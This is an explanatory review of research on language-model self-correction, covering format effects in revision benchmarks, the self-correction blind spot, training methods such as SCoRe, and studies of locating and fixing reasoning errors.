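Forcing an answer removed most of the measured gain on MMLU. The 2B model's 8-point gain became a loss of 0.3 points, and the 9B model's gain fell from 14.5 points to 5.3. The paper reports that forcing an answer closed a median 71% of the gap between the total change and the content change. It describes this as the median of eight settings with at least 8% unreadable first answers, but only six of the listed settings meet that condition, and 71% is the median of those six. The two settings in which the gap closed completely fall below the 8%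 cut-off.

The 4B and 9B models both still gain about 5 points on MMLU. One plausible reason is that some first answers stopped before the reasoning was finished, so the letter the model was forced to give was a guess, and the second pass let it finish reasoning. The answer would really have improved, but that wouldn't mean the model had found a mistake.

### Small models change their answers, larger ones rarely do

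The four Qwen models behave very differently once format effects are removed. The table shows the share of readable answers that changed and, in brackets, the content change in points.

| Test | 0.8B | 2B | 4B | 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 17.2% (−4.7) | 7.5% (−5.3) | 0.3% (+0.3) | 0.8% (−0.7) |
| GSM8K | 4.5% (+1.0) | 15.5% (−2.3) | 0.3% (−0.3) | 0.8% (+0.3) |
| MMLU | 19.9% (−2.3) | 7.4% (−2.3) | 0.0% (0.0) | 3.1% (+0.7) |

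The two smallest models changed many answers and lost accuracy in five of six settings. The 4B and 9B models changed almost none, except on trivia, where the 4B model changed 11% of its answers and gained 3 points. Gemma-4-12B changed no readable answer on any of its three tests. The contrast between sizes is large, but it comes from four models in one family, one at each size, so it can't establish a general law about size.

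The instruction may explain some of this reluctance, since a model limited to a sentence or two of review has little room to find an error. The researchers asked only the 4B model to derive the result again step by step. It changed 2% to 3% of its readable answers, and their content did not improve overall. The researchers also switched off the thinking mode of the Qwen and Gemma models, so the results may not apply to reasoning models.

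One of Zhang's runs is weak evidence about such models. Phi-4-reasoning-plus often hit its length limit, but a separate prompt then asked it for a final answer, and all but 5 of the 1,319 questions had two readable answers. Revision corrected 27 answers and spoiled 31, a net loss of 4. Nearly all of these must be real changes of answer.

Real changes can also be common in models without a thinking mode. *MatSciBench* (2025), a test of reasoning in materials science, tested self-correction in five such models. Revision improved 233 answers and made 342 worse. Only 3.5% of the successful corrections repaired an answer-extraction error, while more than three quarters fixed an error in a formula, a calculation or a concept. So format repair doesn't explain self-correction results in general, and its effect depends on how often the first answers are unreadable.

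### The two largest models

Chen and colleagues later added two much larger models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B, which they reached through a free online service.

| Model and test | Questions | Readable both times | Total change | Content change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hy3, GSM8K | 200 | 72% | +8.0 points | 0 |
| Hy3, MMLU | 153 | 51% | +27.5 points | 0 |
| Nemotron, GSM8K | 200 | 74% | +9.0 points | 0 |
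| Nemotron, MMLU | 200 | 64% | +17.5 points | 0 |
| Nemotron, MATH | 200 | 60% | +15.5 points | 0 |

The 27.5-point gain is the largest in the study, and none of it comes from a readable wrong answer that became right. But four of the five settings have too many unreadable answers to pass the study's entry rule. Hy3's MMLU run stopped early because the service withdrew the model, and only about 78 of its questions had two readable answers. Finding no changes among them is compatible with a true change rate of almost 4%. The researchers didn't run the forced-answer test on these models, so some of the "format" gain may come from models finishing their reasoning.

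Format effects may grow with scale, but a simpler explanation is that the larger models write longer answers and hit the length limit more often, which a higher limit might fix. The results do show that measurements can be misleading even for large models.

### The squeeze on selective revision

If small models change many answers for the worse, a gate that picks the right questions to revise might rescue the useful changes. Whether it can depends on how well the model's confidence separates its wrong answers from its right ones. With *a* as the first accuracy, and if the recovery and harm rates stay the same for the answers it selects, a gate improves on keeping every first answer only when:

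share of wrong answers revised / share of right answers revised > (a × harm rate) / ((1 − a) × recovery rate)

For Qwen3.5-0.8B on ARC, the right-hand side is 2.6, so the gate has to select wrong answers at more than 2.6 times the rate of right ones, and a useful gain requires an even higher ratio. Chen and colleagues estimated that, to gain one point, the confidence signal would have to rank a random wrong answer below a random right one 84% of the time. The best of the five signals they tried did so 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. None of the six settings with the two smallest models passed this test.

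The larger models often had better signals for selecting revisions but almost no revisions to select. Even a perfect gate, one that knew in advance which revisions would help, would have gained at most 3.6 points over the better of two simple policies, revising everything or nothing, and in most settings the gain could have been zero. The researchers call this a squeeze because the small models can't select the changes worth making, while the larger ones have few changes to select from. The small models don't always fit this description, since in two of their six settings a perfect gate would also have gained less than half a point.

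Only Qwen3.5-9B on trivia passed both tests, with the best signal chosen after the results were known. A gate with its signal fixed in advance gained half a point on new questions.

Format may also account for some of the gains from Zhang's gates, whose inputs included whether the first answer was in the right form. On GSM8K, simple gates that used only this kind of information had a median gain of 0.6 points over the first answers, compared with 0.1 for the full gates. The comparison is rough because the two groups cover different sets of models, but gates that use this information may mostly be sending unreadable answers back to be rewritten.

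### The 25.5-point gain of Llama-3.1-8B

Llama-3.1-8B's low first score in Zhang's study already cast doubt on its large GSM8K gain, and its published score adds to the doubt. Meta's description of the model, *Llama 3.1 8B*, reports 84.5% on a test that included eight worked examples and let the model write out its reasoning. In Zhang's test, the model reached only 43.0% even after revision, about half of Meta's figure.

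Ordinary differences in test procedure are too small to explain this. In *GSM8K Evaluation Result*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the user tanliboy could not reproduce Meta's figure and got about 77%. After Meta replied about the prompt format and the style of the examples, scores reached 85%. Across all the variants in the discussion, the same model scored between 75% and 85%.

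If the first answer was given without written reasoning, that would explain much more. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) compares answers with and without a chain of thought. When Llama-3.1-8B had to answer GSM8K questions directly, it scored 20.1%, and only 0.5% of its answers were unreadable. With written reasoning it scored 86.4%. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 39.1% directly and 96.1% with written reasoning. The direct scores are close to the first accuracies in Zhang's table, 17.4% and 35.5%, and some of Zhang's prompts asked for the final answer directly.

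The low starting point has two likely explanations. Many first answers may have been unreadable, in which case much of the gain is format recovery in Chen and colleagues' sense. Alternatively, the answers may have been readable but the model had little room to reason, and the second pass gave it another try. The split would count this second kind of gain as content. Zhang doesn't report how many of this model's first answers were unreadable, but only 18 of 1,319 were for OLMo-3-7B, which also started low at 40.4%. This favours the second explanation.

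Neither explanation is complete, because Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B also started far below their usual level, yet revision raised their scores by less than one point. The difference may come from how the models responded to the review. In a related check of GSM8K runs, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 731 of its 1,319 answers for change, while Olmo-3.1-32B flagged only 26.

Much of the 25.5-point gain may therefore have made up for a handicap in the first attempt, but this is only an inference. Counting the unreadable first answers would test the format explanation, and rerunning the experiment with room for written reasoning would test whether the lack of that room lowered the first score. Until someone does both, the model's 35% recovery rate is poor evidence that it can correct a third of the errors it makes under normal conditions.

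## The same error shown as the model's own or as the user's

A model that leaves its own wrong answer uncorrected may be unable to correct it, or may be able to but never try. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these cases by showing models the same error once in their own answer and once in the user's message. Models corrected the error much more often when it was in the user's message, a gap Tsui calls the self-correction blind spot. The test first appeared in July 2025, and later versions added more models and experiments.

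### One error in two places

A chat model receives a conversation as one text, with markers showing where each speaker's turn begins. Anyone with full control of this text can write the start of the model's turn, and the model then continues as if it had generated those words.

The simplest example in the benchmark asks for the answer to 1 + 1. To present an error as the model's own, Tsui puts the question in the user's turn and starts the model's turn with "The answer is 3." The model can then continue, but in this example it added nothing and ended its turn. To present the same error as the user's, Tsui puts "The answer is 3." right after the question in the user's turn, then opens the model's turn. The model replied that 3 was incorrect and that the answer was 2. Both versions contain the same words in the same order and differ only in the position of the marker that opens the model's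 turn.

A model that corrects the user's error evidently can do the arithmetic, so lack of knowledge doesn't explain why it leaves the same error in its own turn. The size of the gap is:

blind spot = 1 − (share of errors corrected as the model's own / share corrected as the user's)

Suppose a model corrects 80% of errors when they come from the user and 28% when the same errors appear in its own turn. Its blind spot is 1 − 28/80, or 65%. The blind spot is zero if the model corrects both equally often, and negative if it corrects its own errors more often.

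The benchmark has three sets of problems. SCLI5, short for "Self-Correct Like I am 5", contains trivial questions with wrong answers, such as that C comes after A. For GSM8K-SC, GPT-4.1 put one mistake into each of 1,313 GSM8K solutions. PRM800K-SC contains harder mathematics problems with mistakes that a language model really made, though not the model under test. Tsui ran all three sets on 14 open-weight models without a reasoning mode, or with that mode switched off. These are the averages:

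| Set | Problems | User's errors corrected | Own errors corrected | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 286 | 91.0% | 49.9% | 45% |
| GSM8K-SC | 1,313 | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79% |
| PRM800K-SC | 448 | 62.0% | 20.0% | 68% |

The blind spots in the table are calculated from the averages in each row. Tsui reports an overall blind spot of 64.5%. Four of the models also took tests of logical deduction and tracking shuffled objects, where the average blind spot was similar, at 62.8%. Length limits distorted several of the revision experiments but matter less here. When Tsui raised the limit on PRM800K-SC from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, most scores changed by only a few points.

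The two versions differ both in who seems to have made the error and in how much the model has left to write. "The answer is 3." is a complete answer, so the natural next step in the model's own turn is to stop, whereas after a user's turn the model still has a whole reply to write. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate these two differences, and so attributes the effect to the text's "conversational role" rather than its authorship.

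An experiment on Qwen3.5-27B in *Position Matters More Than Channel* (Ni, 2026) suggests that authorship alone may matter little. The model saw a correct worked answer to a multiple-choice question, either as its own earlier turn or as another participant's solution. It then read a note naming a wrong option and, always in a new turn, had to keep or change the answer. The worked answer reduced the note's effect by 22.3 percentage points when it appeared as the model's own and by 22.2 points when it appeared as someone else's. Ni can't rule out a difference of about five points, and the comparison covers only questions the model had first answered correctly.

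The model had trouble correcting its wrong first answers when it saw them again. Given a note that stated only the right option, it corrected 80.2% of them when it saw just the question and the note, but 23.3% when its own wrong solution came first. Adding a correct explanation to the note raised the lower rate to 71.4%.

### Larger models and reasoning models

Larger models tended to have smaller blind spots, but with large exceptions. On PRM800K-SC, the six models with at least 70 billion parameters had an average blind spot of 49%, compared with 83% for the eight smaller ones. Comparisons within model families are less tidy:

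| Model | User's errors corrected | Own errors corrected | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.1% | 2.0% | 89% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 35.9% | 24.6% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.6% | 14.1% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61.2% | 15.4% | 75% |
| Qwen3-14B | 70.5% | 25.4% | 64% |
| Qwen3-32B | 75.4% | 8.3% | 89% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 78.6% | 34.8% | 56% |

On this set, a tenfold increase in size made almost no difference to Qwen2.5, and Qwen3-32B corrected far fewer of its own errors than Qwen3-14B. A small blind spot does not mean that a model corrects itself well. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-14B corrected about the same share of errors in their own turns, and Llama's blind spot is half as large only because it corrected far fewer of the user's errors.

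Outsiders can't write the start of the model's turn for most commercial models, but Tsui was able to test two from Anthropic. The average blind spot was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, the stronger of the two. On the trivial questions, however, Sonnet 4 corrected only 42.7% of its own errors, compared with 69.2% for Haiku, although it corrected more of the user's errors (99.7% compared with 82.2%). On GSM8K-SC, Sonnet 4 corrected 65.5% of its own errors, twice as many as Haiku.

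Reasoning models, which often check their work unprompted, had small or negative blind spots. Qwen3-32B gives the cleanest comparison because its reasoning mode can be switched on and off. Averaged over the three sets, it corrected 4.5% of the errors in its own turn with the mode off and 89.4% with it on. The number of parameters was the same both times, so size can't explain the difference.

### Training data without corrections

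Tsui's proposed explanation is fine-tuning, in which developers train a model further on example conversations so that it answers questions and follows instructions. People who write or select these examples prefer polished answers, so the model rarely sees one that begins with a mistake and then corrects it. To test this, Tsui counted words such as "wait", "but", "however" and "hold on" in public training sets. In five ordinary sets, the median example contained none, and 95% of examples contained at most one. In two large sets of texts written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. Reasoning texts are much longer, which accounts for part of the difference, and "but" often has nothing to do with a correction.

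If models are able to correct their own errors but usually don't, a small prompt should be enough to make them do it. Tsui added the single word "Wait" after the error in the model's turn and let the model continue, which reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. The share of their own errors that models corrected rose from 49.9% to 95.7% on SCLI5, from 18.3% to 79.6% on GSM8K-SC and from 20.0% to 50.4% on PRM800K-SC. "But" and "However" also helped, though less.

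The 89.3% figure slightly overstates how complete the remedy is. On SCLI5, models with "Wait" corrected more of their own errors than of the user's, and this negative blind spot lowers the average. On PRM800K-SC, the hardest set, a blind spot of about 19% remained. Adding "Wait" also both introduces a word that often comes before a correction and makes it unnatural for the model to stop there. The experiment therefore supports the idea that models lack a habit of correction, but it fits equally well with the simpler explanation that they had no occasion to continue.

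A more practical limitation is that all 2,047 problems contain an error. Users would have to add "Wait" to correct answers too, and the benchmark can't measure how many of those the added word would make wrong.

Training can change the behavior more permanently. Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces, records of a reasoning model's working that include its corrections. Although over 98% of the traces had nothing to do with mathematics, the average blind spot fell by 76.0%, and the model corrected 36.3% of its own errors on GSM8K-SC, up from 1.9%. Some of the reduction on that set came from the ratio's denominator, because the model now corrected only 55.6% of the user's errors, down from 65.2%. Had that share stayed the same, the blind spot there would be 44% instead of 35%.

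Another experiment with Llama-3.1-8B suggests that such training mainly makes a model try to correct itself more often. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) studies models that recover while researchers push them off topic by altering their internal computations. It fine-tuned the Llama model on invented responses that start off topic, admit the mistake and then answer properly. With more of these examples in the training data, the model tried to correct itself more often, but the success rate of its attempts did not rise. The continued interference may have limited that rate, so better training might still raise it.

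### A direction inside the model

Tsui also looked for the difference between the two versions inside the model. As a model reads text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. For each planted error, Tsui recorded the activations at the error's last token, once with the error in the model's turn and once with it in the user's turn. The average difference is a direction in the space of activations:

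role direction = average of (activations for own error − activations for user's error)

Subtracting a multiple of this direction should make the model process its own error more like a user's, although the text stays the same. Subtracting three times the direction at one layer raised the share of its own errors that Llama-3.1-8B corrected on GSM8K-SC from 1.9% to 25.8%. A random change of the same size had no effect, and adding the direction reduced corrections to zero. The direction came from GSM8K-SC alone but also worked on the other two sets, which suggests that it represents the speaker's role more than the content of a particular problem.

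This is good evidence that the role of the text influences whether the model corrects it. But the role direction doesn't account for everything, since the same model corrected 65.2% of the errors when they were actually in the user's turn. Adding "Wait" also seems to work differently, because it barely moved the activations along this direction. Tsui ran these tests on only two models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

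### A spectral theory of the blind spot

In July 2026, Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, proposed a mathematical explanation. A model's internal state changes with every token, and a small disturbance in one state carries over into the next. For each step *t*, a matrix J(t) describes how the new state responds to a small change in the previous one. Multiplying these matrices gives the effect over the whole text:

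F = J(1) × J(2) × … × J(T)

The spectral radius of F, written ρ, indicates whether disturbances grow or fade when F acts on them repeatedly. Petrova and Vejsiu argue that if ρ is below 1, an error fades and the model can correct it. In their account, if ρ is 1 or more, the error persists in the model's state and makes the wrong continuation look plausible, which produces the blind spot. They report a ρ of 1.31 and a blind spot of 64.2% for Llama-3-8B, and a ρ of 0.74 and a blind spot of 7.4% for the reasoning model QwQ-32B.

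The theory could complement the one about training data, since training might raise or lower ρ. But the argument has serious faults. According to its second main result, a word such as "Wait" triggers correction only if its effect on the model's state, measured from 0 to 1, exceeds (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). For Llama-3-8B this threshold is −0.13, so any word would meet it. Petrova and Vejsiu concede that the threshold is "vacuous" when ρ is 1 or more, but those are exactly the cases in which their theory predicts a blind spot. To explain why "Wait" works, they use a ρ of 0.95, for which the theory predicts no blind spot to remove. The proof also derives the opposite condition, that the word's effect must be smaller than the threshold.

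The theory also fits the original experiment poorly. It treats the model's own error as a disturbance in its internal state and the user's error as fixed text. In Tsui's test, both errors are fixed text that the model reads. The only remaining support is a reported association between ρ and the size of the blind spot, but the models with a low ρ are also the ones trained to reason, so the association doesn't show that ρ causes the blind spot.

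### Errors that models really made

All the blind spots so far were measured with planted errors, which the model under test did not make. Tsui also collected real wrong answers from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and showed each model its own errors as if the user had made them. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of these errors, depending on the model and the source of the problems.

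When errors appeared in the user's turn, the models corrected far fewer of their own real errors than planted ones. Qwen2.5-7B corrected 89.5% of the planted errors in GSM8K-SC but only 6.4% of its own real errors from ProcessBench, a collection of model-written mathematics solutions. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 65.2% and 9.9%. Difficulty explains part of the gap, because ProcessBench includes olympiad problems, but the models still corrected only 10.5% to 12.5% of their real errors when the two hardest groups of problems were excluded.

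Most of the gap probably comes from how each test selects its problems. Suppose a model can solve 900 of 1,000 problems. If a researcher plants an error in a solution to every problem, the model can correct about 900 of them, or 90%. Its real errors all come from the 100 problems it failed. If it would solve 10 of those on another attempt, it can correct about 10% of its real errors. Tests with planted errors therefore mostly measure whether a model corrects mistakes that it is able to correct, while tests with real errors mostly measure that ability.

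The blind-spot formula is uninformative for natural errors. The test includes these errors because the model left them uncorrected, so the share corrected in its own turn is zero by design. The formula would give a blind spot of 100% if the model corrected even one error from the user's turn.

Tsui treats the 4.3% to 10.8% as a lower bound on the errors that a model could have caught but didn't. This is reasonable, since a model may also leave a user's error alone even when it could correct it. However, some of the successes may come from solving the problem afresh. A prompt that asks for a check may also help models correct more errors. In Yin Li's test, models told to check each step repaired 17% to 29% of their real errors on GSM8K, though those were different models and easier problems.

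How often a model corrects a planted error also depends on the kind of error. *Reviser* (2026) describes language models that can delete words as they write, and measures how likely they are to delete a planted mistake. The probability was at least 0.85 when the mistake repeated the previous token, and just over 0.5 when it was a token from nearby text, like the mistakes in their training. For a wrong but plausible token it was 0.05, hardly more than the 0.04 for a correct one. A test that uses conspicuous mistakes can therefore make a model look good at correcting itself even if it misses the plausible mistakes it is more likely to make.

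The blind spot therefore accounts for a small part of the three small models' failures. Adding "Wait" or changing the role of the text can help only with errors the model can correct, which seem to be roughly one in ten or twenty for these models. Stronger models might correct a larger share, but Tsui did not test them on their own natural errors.

### SCoRe and the problem of repeated answers

If prompts can only bring out an ability that is already there, training might add to it. The best-known early attempt is SCoRe (Kumar et al., 2024), which uses reinforcement learning. The model writes two answers to each problem, a program scores both against the answer key, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

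An alternative is supervised fine-tuning on examples of successful corrections, but the mistakes in those examples may differ from the ones the model makes later. Training can also end in collapse, where the model repeats its first answer almost unchanged.

SCoRe tries to prevent collapse by training in two stages. The first stage improves the second answer while keeping the first answer close to what the original model would write. The second stage rewards both answers, with a bonus when the second improves on the first. Without such measures, collapse is common. *MM-ReCoder* (2026), which trains a model to write code that reproduces a chart, tested a simpler scheme in which half the training examples involved no correction. The resulting model repeated its first output in 63% of cases, and revision raised its average score by 0.05%.

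According to *PAG* (2025), SCoRe can still collapse because it always requires a second answer, even when the first doesn't need one. In *PAG*'s method, the model judges its first answer and writes another only if it judges the first to be wrong. How much the model gains therefore depends on how well it judges its own answers.

### Training on critiques

In January 2026, Wang, Song and colleagues reported results in *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* that can be converted into recovery and harm rates. They had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, answer mathematics problems and then critique its own answers. In a step they call self-critique fine-tuning, they trained the model on only the critiques that ended in the right answer, whether those critiques repaired a wrong solution or confirmed a right one. They then applied reinforcement learning, rewarding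 both right answers and the quality of the model's checking. GPT-4o rated the checking, with a heavy penalty for marking correct steps as wrong or approving incorrect ones.

To test the model as a reviser, the researchers gave it another model's answers to the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition. Seven of those answers were right and 23 were wrong. The last column shows how often the same model solved the problems when it saw only the questions.

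| Reviser | Wrong answers recovered | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy after revision | Accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 of 23 (4%) | 2 of 7 (29%) | 20.0% | 55.6% |
| After fine-tuning on critiques | 4 of 23 (17%) | 1 of 7 (14%) | 33.3% | 60.2% |
| After reinforcement learning | 9 of 23 (39%) | 1 of 7 (14%) | 50.0% | 63.1% |

The recovery rate rose about ninefold. The fall in the harm rate comes from one answer, which is far too little to show an effect. The increase in recoveries is harder to explain by chance, but the estimate is still rough because it is based on only 23 wrong answers.

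The last column shows the model's accuracy when it solves the problems alone. Before training, it solved more than half of them this way, but only 20% when it was shown another model's answer. Even after both kinds of training, it did better without the first answer than with it. The two columns aren't fully comparable, because the accuracy alone is an average over 16 attempts. Still, the training seems mostly to have reduced the damage done by seeing a wrong answer, with a much smaller effect, 7.5 points, on the model's ability to solve the problems.

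### Training on verdicts

A month later, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained models only to judge whether their own answers were right. Each training batch contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so a model could not succeed by always giving the same verdict. The researchers then tested how well these models judged another model's solutions, and compared them with models trained in the ordinary way to solve problems.

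| Model | Verdict accuracy before | After training to solve | After training to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training to judge helped the smallest model most. For the largest model, ordinary training in problem-solving worked almost as well as training to judge. The study doesn't report recovery or harm rates, and its verdict accuracies don't separate false acceptances from false rejections.

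Learning to judge also made the models better at solving problems. On six mathematics tests, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 21.7% after training to judge and 20.2% after the same number of steps of training to solve. The 7-billion-parameter model scored about the same either way (38.4% and 38.9%), but wrote a quarter as much text after training to judge.

In the study's direct test of correction, GPT-4.1 inserted errors into partial solutions to 1,545 problems, and the models had to continue from there. Models trained to judge reached the right answer more often than the original models or models trained to solve. Because the errors were planted, some of this improvement may come from a stronger tendency to correct, much as in the fine-tuning experiment with Llama-3.1-8B.

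### Holding a right answer and giving up a wrong one

A model that has learned to correct itself should also keep its right answers when someone argues against them. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) tested this in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*. They asked Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B 327 questions, showed them arguments for an answer from each of 17 challengers, most of them other models, and recorded each final answer. Training both models with SCoRe improved their first answers but not how they dealt with challenges. In a related test, Qwen3-8B gave up a right answer in 10.3% of all cases before SCoRe training and in 12.2% after it. SCoRe trains for a task in which nobody argues for another answer, so the test shows a limit on how far the training carries over and doesn't refute the original SCoRe results.

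Abbasloo and Cheng then trained the models on disagreement. Each model answers a question, argues against its own answer, judges whether the argument is right and gives a final answer. The rewards depend on the first answer, the judgment and the final answer. The penalties for abandoning a right answer and for refusing a valid correction are equal.

| Qwen3-8B's final answer | Before training | After training |
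|---|---|---|
| Kept a right answer against a wrong challenge | 53.3% | 88.9% |
| Gave up a wrong answer for a right one | 84.1% | 53.3% |

The harm rate under a wrong challenge fell from 46.7% to 11.1%, but the recovery rate under a correct challenge also fell, by 31 percentage points. Overall accuracy after a challenge rose by 12.3 points.

The trained model was clearly more likely to keep its first answer. To find out whether it had also become better at telling good challenges from bad ones, Abbasloo and Cheng divided its odds of keeping a right answer by its odds of keeping a wrong one. The ratio would be 1 if the model were equally likely to keep either. It rose from 6.0 before training to 9.1 after, so the model did become more discriminating. But the shift towards keeping its first answer was large, and a model that makes this shift will miss more valid corrections whenever its challengers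 are right more often than it is.

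## Finding an error, fixing it, and whose error it is

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested separately whether models can find a mistake and whether they can fix it. They concluded that the models of the time were poor at finding mistakes but could often fix one when given its location.

### Finding the first wrong step

Tyen and colleagues collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that PaLM 2 Unicorn, a large Google model, had written for five kinds of puzzle. In one puzzle, the model had to sort "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity" alphabetically, but its fourth step put three of the words in order and left out "hypochlorite". For four kinds of puzzle, at least three people with no special training marked the first wrong step in each solution, and they almost always agreed. A program marked the solutions to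 the fifth kind, which requires closing brackets in the right order.

Five models then had to name the first wrong step or report that there was none, and only the exact step counted. GPT-4 did best, with 52.9% accuracy when it judged each step in turn. GPT-3.5 reached at most 14.8%, and PaLM 2, which was looking for its own mistakes, reached at most 24.7%. Judging every step also led models to report more mistakes in solutions that had none, probably because each judgment is another chance of a false alarm.

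These scores are now out of date. In February 2026, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, published results for reasoning models on the same test:

| Puzzle | GPT-4 | Qwen3-30B, ordinary | Qwen3-30B, reasoning | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing brackets | 17.1% | 15.2% | 38.1% | 88.7% |
| Logical deduction | 40.7% | 57.2% | 76.8% | 82.7% |
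| Arithmetic | 44.0% | 76.0% | 76.4% | 91.0% |
| Tracking swapped objects | 62.3% | 82.9% | 83.8% | 92.0% |
| Sorting words | 35.0% | 2.8% | 50.8% | 64.3% |

The two Qwen models are the same size. The table slightly understates GPT-4's ability, because GPT-4 had to judge each whole solution at once. When Tyen and colleagues let it reason about every step, it reached 90.7% on tracking objects, almost as high as o3's score, though it did much worse on logical deduction. PaLM 2 made all the mistakes in the test, so the high scores show that newer models can find an older model's errors, but not how well they find their own.

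### Fixing an error in a known place

Tyen and colleagues tested correction using the true location of each mistake in PaLM 2's solutions. They deleted the wrong step and everything after it. PaLM 2 then had up to eight attempts to write a different step, and continued from there to a new answer. For comparison, the researchers also cut the solutions at random steps.

| Puzzle | Recovery rate, true location | Recovery rate, random location | Harm rate, true location | Harm rate, random location |
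|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 15.9% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| Arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0% | 8.9% |
| Tracking swapped objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Sorting words | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% | 15.6% |

Tyen (2024) points out in *Can large language models identify and correct their mistakes?* that a solution can contain a mistake and still end in the right answer. The procedure can therefore harm right answers even when the mistake's location is correct. The harm rates are rough because most of the puzzles had only 45 solutions with right answers.

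Knowing the true location raised the recovery rate to between 1.7 and 3.5 times the rate for a random cut. But "can correct them" is a generous description, because on every puzzle more than half of the wrong answers stayed wrong even when the model was given the mistake's exact location. Tyen and colleagues also calculate that on the tracking puzzle, the procedure would raise accuracy to 68.6% if it started at 50%, but lower it to 92.8% if it started at 99%.

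PaLM 2 also never had to identify its mistake, because the researchers had removed it. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) call the result "perhaps unsurprising", since continuing from correct steps takes only the abilities needed to write a first answer. They made the task harder by having models find the wrong step themselves. Eight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters wrote solutions one step at a time. If the answer key showed that an answer was wrong, the model named its first wrong step and continued from the step before it, several times if necessary. Samanta and colleagues report an improvement of 20% to 40% over ordinary chains of thought. Part of this came from writing in separate steps, and the answer key also prevented models from revising right answers. The larger models located their own errors more precisely.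 The same procedure helped less when models wrote continuous text and had to quote the faulty passage.

Trivia questions test correction differently, because a short factual answer has no steps to recheck. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, asked Gemma 3 27B 7,227 trivia questions, had it judge each of its answers and then let it answer again. It accepted 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. It then changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of the wrong ones it had accepted. About a third of the changed answers were right in both groups, so noticing an error made Gemma more likely to change its answer but had little to do with whether the new answer was right.

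### GPT-4 on its own errors and on other models' errors

If fixing an error is a separate ability, it may also depend on which model made the error. The most direct early comparison is a by-product of *Learning From Mistakes Makes LLM Better Reasoner* (An, Ma and colleagues, 2023), which used GPT-4 to produce corrected solutions as training data. GPT-4 was given wrong solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset and had to name the wrong step, explain it and rewrite the solution from there. It corrected 37.5% of the wrong solutions by LLaMA-2-70B and 26.9% of those by GPT-3.5, but only 8.0% of its own (217 of 2,696).

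An and colleagues also checked by hand 50 of GPT-4's corrections to LLaMA-2-70B's solutions on the easier GSM8K benchmark. All 50 reached the right final answer, but they rated four as poor because GPT-4 had missed the wrong step or explained it badly. When GPT-3.5 made the corrections instead, nearly half of the 20 they inspected were poor.

An and colleagues suggest that the gap between 8.0% and 37.5% may reflect the difficulty of the questions rather than blindness to one's own work. GPT-4's errors come from harder questions, so they are harder for anyone to correct. The models' ordinary scores on MATH show how large this selection effect could be. Suppose GPT-4 ignored the solution it was given and solved each problem again, always with the same result as before. It would correct none of its own errors. LLaMA-2-70B solves 135 of every 1,000 problems and GPT-4 solves 425. If GPT-4 solves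 every problem that LLaMA solves, it also solves 290 of the 865 that LLaMA fails, so it would correct 34% of LLaMA's errors.

| Author of the wrong solutions | Author's own score on MATH | Share GPT-4 repaired | Share it would repair by solving again |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-70B | 13.5% | 37.5% | 34% |
| GPT-3.5 | 34.1% | 26.9% | 13% |
| GPT-4 | 42.5% | 8.0% | 0% |

The last column ranks the three authors in the same order as the experiment did, even though this imaginary GPT-4 ignores who wrote each answer. The column's figure for GPT-3.5 is too low, but it would rise if GPT-3.5 solved some problems that GPT-4 fails. The calculation is rough, since the scores come from the test problems and the corrections from the training problems, but it shows that the gap could exist even if GPT-4 had no special difficulty correcting its own errors.

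### Same questions, different authors

An experiment that separates the effect of authorship from that of difficulty must have an evaluator judge its own and other models' wrong answers to the same questions, without knowing who wrote them. Tsui partly does this by planting the same error in different speakers' turns, but the models did not make those errors themselves.

Choosing two equally accurate models doesn't remove the selection effect. In *RiddleBench* (Halder, Saji and colleagues, 2025), QwQ-32B judged flawed reasoning about puzzles from Indian civil service mock exams. It flagged 286 of 648 flawed solutions by DeepSeek-R1 (44.1%) but only 133 of 768 of its own (17.3%), although both models solve about 51% of the puzzles. Halder and colleagues attribute the gap to "self-confirmation bias". However, QwQ had failed every puzzle behind its own errors, while DeepSeek-R1's errors probably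 include many puzzles that QwQ can solve. The selection effect may be weaker for spotting errors than for repairing them, since *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that a problem's difficulty had no consistent effect on how many wrong answers verifiers rejected.

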